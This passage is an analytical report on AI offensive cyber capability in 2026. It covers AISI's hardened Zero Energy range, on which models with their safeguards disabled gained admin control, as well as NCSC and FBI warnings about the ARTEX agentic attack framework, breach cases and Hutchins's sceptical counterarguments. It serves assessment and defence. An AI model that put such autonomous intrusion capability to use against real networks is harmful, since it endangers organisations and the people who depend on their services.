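AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has separate sections for office work, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and attack-detection software on each computer. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section.

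The designers of the earlier ranges had planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says this range had no deliberately planted route, so the models had to find their own.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
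| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra started a twelfth run, but an unrelated fault cut it short. Its median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

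Twelve successes out of twelve is impressive, but a model with a true success rate of 80% would do that about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). A bigger limitation is that all the runs used the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how the models would do on others.

Several conditions also favoured the models:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks.
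- The network had automatic protection but no SOC, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion.
- A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details.
- AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which keeps stored login secrets out of an intruder's reach, because they did not work well in the simulation.

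Because of the configuration error, the test provides little evidence about whether the models could have got into the network from outside. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. AISI ran all these tests without internet access, so the models could not reach real systems as some had done in the summer.

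The task may have been harder than a real attack in other ways, because the simulated company had no careless staff or forgotten old servers, which often let intruders in. AISI also thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. It wants them read as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

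A second evaluator, Irregular, found a large but less complete improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". The improvement is therefore real, but the perfect score on Zero Energy probably exaggerates how reliable the models would be elsewhere.

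### The NCSC's "major step change"

On 1 December, the day AISI published its results, Peter Haigh responded in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Parts of the post are more cautious than its title. Haigh wrote that the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the results also gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

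But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. This is plausible even though the test favoured the models, because Zero Energy, the simulated company, may be more secure than many real ones. A company with no security operations centre (SOC) and a badly configured router would be in much the same position as Zero Energy.

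Most attackers cannot use GPT-6.2 Astra as AISI did, because OpenAI puts safeguards on the public version. Haigh is partly concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers without a supplier being able to monitor them or cut off access. According to Help Net Security, he cites AISI's finding that such models are four to six months behind the best closed ones, and expects models comparable to Astra to be openly available during 2027.

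That date is an extrapolation. In a July study, AISI found that the gap was narrower than in 2025, when it had been six to ten months, but warned that this might not hold for the more recent jumps in capability. That month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, which its developer was about to release openly. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model well below the most recent leading models, including on The Last Ones. Attackers may therefore have to wait longer than Haigh expects, but even a year's delay would give an organisation with many old systems little time to replace them.

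Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. This makes Chismon's problem worse, because a company whose change board meets once a week cannot patch within hours unless it approves some changes in advance.

### The year to August 2026

When Chismon made his prediction, nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record patching, as Martin noted the next day.

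The NCSC's Annual Review, published in November, covers 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026. In that period, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks, and 337 of the incidents needed its support. It classed 80 of them as nationally significant, meaning they had a substantial impact on national security, the economy or critical infrastructure. HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* gives the figures for earlier years.

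| Year to August | Incidents the NCSC handled | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | 89 |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 |

Incidents fell by 21% between 2025 and 2026, and nationally significant ones fell by 61%. If AI had already made serious attacks on Britain much more common, these figures would probably have risen.

The larger fall should be treated with some caution, however. The NCSC classed 48% of the incidents it handled in 2025 as nationally significant, but only 24% in 2026. Either the incidents became less serious or officials classified them more strictly. ITPro's account of the review does not mention a change in the definition, but two officials can apply the same definition differently. The number of nationally significant incidents also more than doubled in 2025 before falling below its 2024 level, so 2025 may have been an unusual year. A moderate effect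 from AI would be hard to see in figures that vary this much.

The review found attackers using AI. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers had adapted and retrained open models for their intelligence work. Ukrainian authorities found malware, linked to a Russian group, that used a language model to write its commands. CrowdStrike said that a group linked to China had used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. A small team working by hand would find it hard to attack about 18 organisations a day, but the figure does not show how many attacks succeeded.

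The NCSC had observed attackers using AI in real attacks, but none of that use had enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote services.

The review can't be used to test Chismon's prediction, because the period it covers ended three weeks before he published his post, but its total of 429 incidents gives a baseline for later years. When Richard Horne launched the review on 3 November, he made a more specific forecast, warning of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in the coming months, as The Straits Times reported. If next year's total is no higher, his forecast will be hard to defend.

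### The rise since September

The attacks the NCSC reported in the autumn mostly involved agentic offensive frameworks, in which an AI model plans a step, examines the result and adjusts its next attempt. The best known is ARTEX, whose developer added AI to an existing scanning tool and released it in July 2026, according to TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools*. The developer stopped publishing the code after reports of misuse, but others had already copied it.

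The warnings came within three weeks of each other:

- On 5 November CERT-EU, which handles cyber security emergencies for EU institutions, said that several groups around the world were using ARTEX to automate their attacks.
- On 13 November the FBI said that attackers had used it against organisations globally since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) reports both notices.
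- On 24 November the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

Chismon wrote the NCSC's post with two others, so it does not independently confirm his prediction. But CERT-EU and the FBI had described the same pattern before he did.

Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) gives the fullest account of the post. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their agents' tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The agents made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. An agent can try one way into a system after another, learn from each failure and start again later. The NCSC also found the agent frameworks noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that future ones might be stealthier.

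The NCSC calls the rise "marked" but gives no figure, and the rise started from a low base. Nobody could have used ARTEX before July, so almost any use of it in the autumn would be an increase. Some of the attackers may have switched from older tools, like the gang that attacks 100 companies a month whichever tools it uses. The NCSC's post is therefore good evidence that attackers have adopted AI, fairly good evidence that they are attempting more attacks with it, and weaker evidence that attacks have increased overall.

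Counts of servers don't show whether AI-enabled attacks have grown. The 10,848 services that Infrawatch found running such frameworks were on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Another company, Censys, counted only ARTEX and found around 1,500 copies exposed to the internet. Roughly 10% of these, or about 150, were on machines that also ran a tool commonly used in attacks, and some of those machines may belong to testers. Neither count would include servers that attackers hide well, or show how many organisations each server attacked, which could be thousands or none.

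### Breaches and their effects

According to *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* in Brazil's Folha de Pernambuco, the NCSC said that the autumn's attacks had made some services unavailable and compromised some systems, but did not say how many. Few individual cases are public, and the evidence for AI's role is much stronger in some than in others.

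| Incident in 2026 | Public evidence that attackers used AI | Known effects |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, October | Commission confirmed the use of a public AI tool, reportedly ARTEX | Personnel systems disrupted for more than ten days |
| DWP, November | Government inferred it from the speed and nature of the attack | Online services still down days later |
| Belgian supermarkets, November | None | Fridges warmed up and shops threw food away |

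The European Commission's case is the strongest. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it publicly on 19 November, after the news site Politico had reported it. Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) reports that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. The Commission had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand, but its investigation was still open.

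The attack on the DWP happened on 26 November. Pension and benefit payments continued, and the department said it had found no evidence of lost customer data. The Jakarta Post also lists the Canadian government as a recent target of AI-assisted attacks.

Not every recent incident can be counted as evidence that AI-enabled attacks have grown. Refrigeration failed at dozens of Belgian supermarkets in early November, after reports of similar attacks on hundreds of French ones. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* reports that nobody has conclusively established the cause in Belgium or confirmed a link with France. These incidents did more visible damage to ordinary people than many confirmed AI attacks, but investigators have not published evidence that AI was involved.

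In both government cases, defenders caused some of the disruption. The Commission took several applications offline as "a protective and preventive measure", its spokesman said in Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). The British government did the same with online welfare and pension services. This may well have been right, since an intruder with more time might have stolen claimants' records. But because defenders took these services offline, the length of an outage is a poor measure of what the attackers achieved. The shutdowns also illustrate Chismon's point about defensive actions on live systems, since even a correct action can leave people unable to update a benefit claim.

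AI-enabled attacks have succeeded, and at least one seriously disrupted an organisation's daily work. No confirmed case has caused losses close to those from WannaCry or NotPetya.

### Hutchins's doubts

Marcus Hutchins made the best case against alarm in a 2026 essay. He argued that automated attacks are old, that most attackers had not adopted generative AI, and that good defence does not need generative AI.

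Hutchins is right that large-scale automated attacks are decades old. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that spread by itself, infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of computers infected by another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled every 8.5 seconds. Hutchins says that an empty web server connected to the internet today would probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated attempts a day. A large number of attempts therefore doesn't show that attackers are using AI.

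The November reports don't change this, but they describe a different kind of automation. A worm repeats the same few methods and moves on when they fail, while an agentic framework can examine why a method failed and try another. As a result, 1,000 attempts by an agent on one company may be more dangerous than 1,000 by a worm.

The evidence bears most directly on Hutchins's claim that AI-automated attacks are "extremely rare". He argued that generative AI is slower than ordinary software, that criminals prefer to buy ready-made services, and that ransomware gangs already succeed often enough without it. After the warnings from the NCSC, the FBI and CERT-EU, his claim looks out of date. His account of how criminals choose their tools has held up better, because ARTEX was ready-made and free to copy, and cheap open models can run it. He may also still be right that most criminals don't use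 generative AI, since none of the agencies said what share do.

Hutchins's argument about cost has held up worst. Using AISI's April results, he calculated that each successful attack on The Last Ones with Claude Mythos Preview would cost between $8,000 and $42,000, and pointed out that a criminal could hire several people for that. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, which is much harder, cost $168. The comparison is rough, because Hutchins assumed that each attempt would use its full budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text by which companies charge for AI). But the cost per token was also lower. He assumed $25 to $125 per million tokens, while GPT-6.2 Astra's run averaged about $2.30. A criminal can't buy that model without its safeguards, but the price shows how quickly human hackers could lose their cost advantage.

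The NCSC largely agrees with him on hardening. It wrote in November that best practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. Much of its advice on the frameworks needs no AI, such as closing services that outsiders don't need and limiting how many requests each account can make. An agent that needs 36,000 requests to find a weakness in a company's website would finish in six minutes at 100 requests a second. If the company allowed each account only ten a minute, an agent using one account would need 60 hours, however capable it was. It could spread the work over many accounts, so the NCSC also recommends slowing down the creation of new ones.

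Zero Energy is harder to reconcile with Hutchins's view, because the models took control of the network even though AISI had hardened it. But AISI had turned off Credential Guard, one of the main protections he recommends. A fairer test would use a network with Credential Guard and the automatic lockouts he favours.

The NCSC and Hutchins disagree about the longer term. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agency expects AI and agentic defence to become the best way to deal with these attacks once the programmes mature. Hutchins thinks responding to attacks is much harder for an agent than carrying them out, partly because the attacker gets mostly clear results, as Chismon also argues. If attackers adopted sophisticated AI frameworks at scale, Hutchins wrote, "all bets are going to be off" for SOCs that rely on AI.

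That is close to the second half of Chismon's prediction, and the autumn's attacks have provided almost no public evidence about it. A European Commission spokesman declined to tell journalists whether the Commission had used AI to defend itself.
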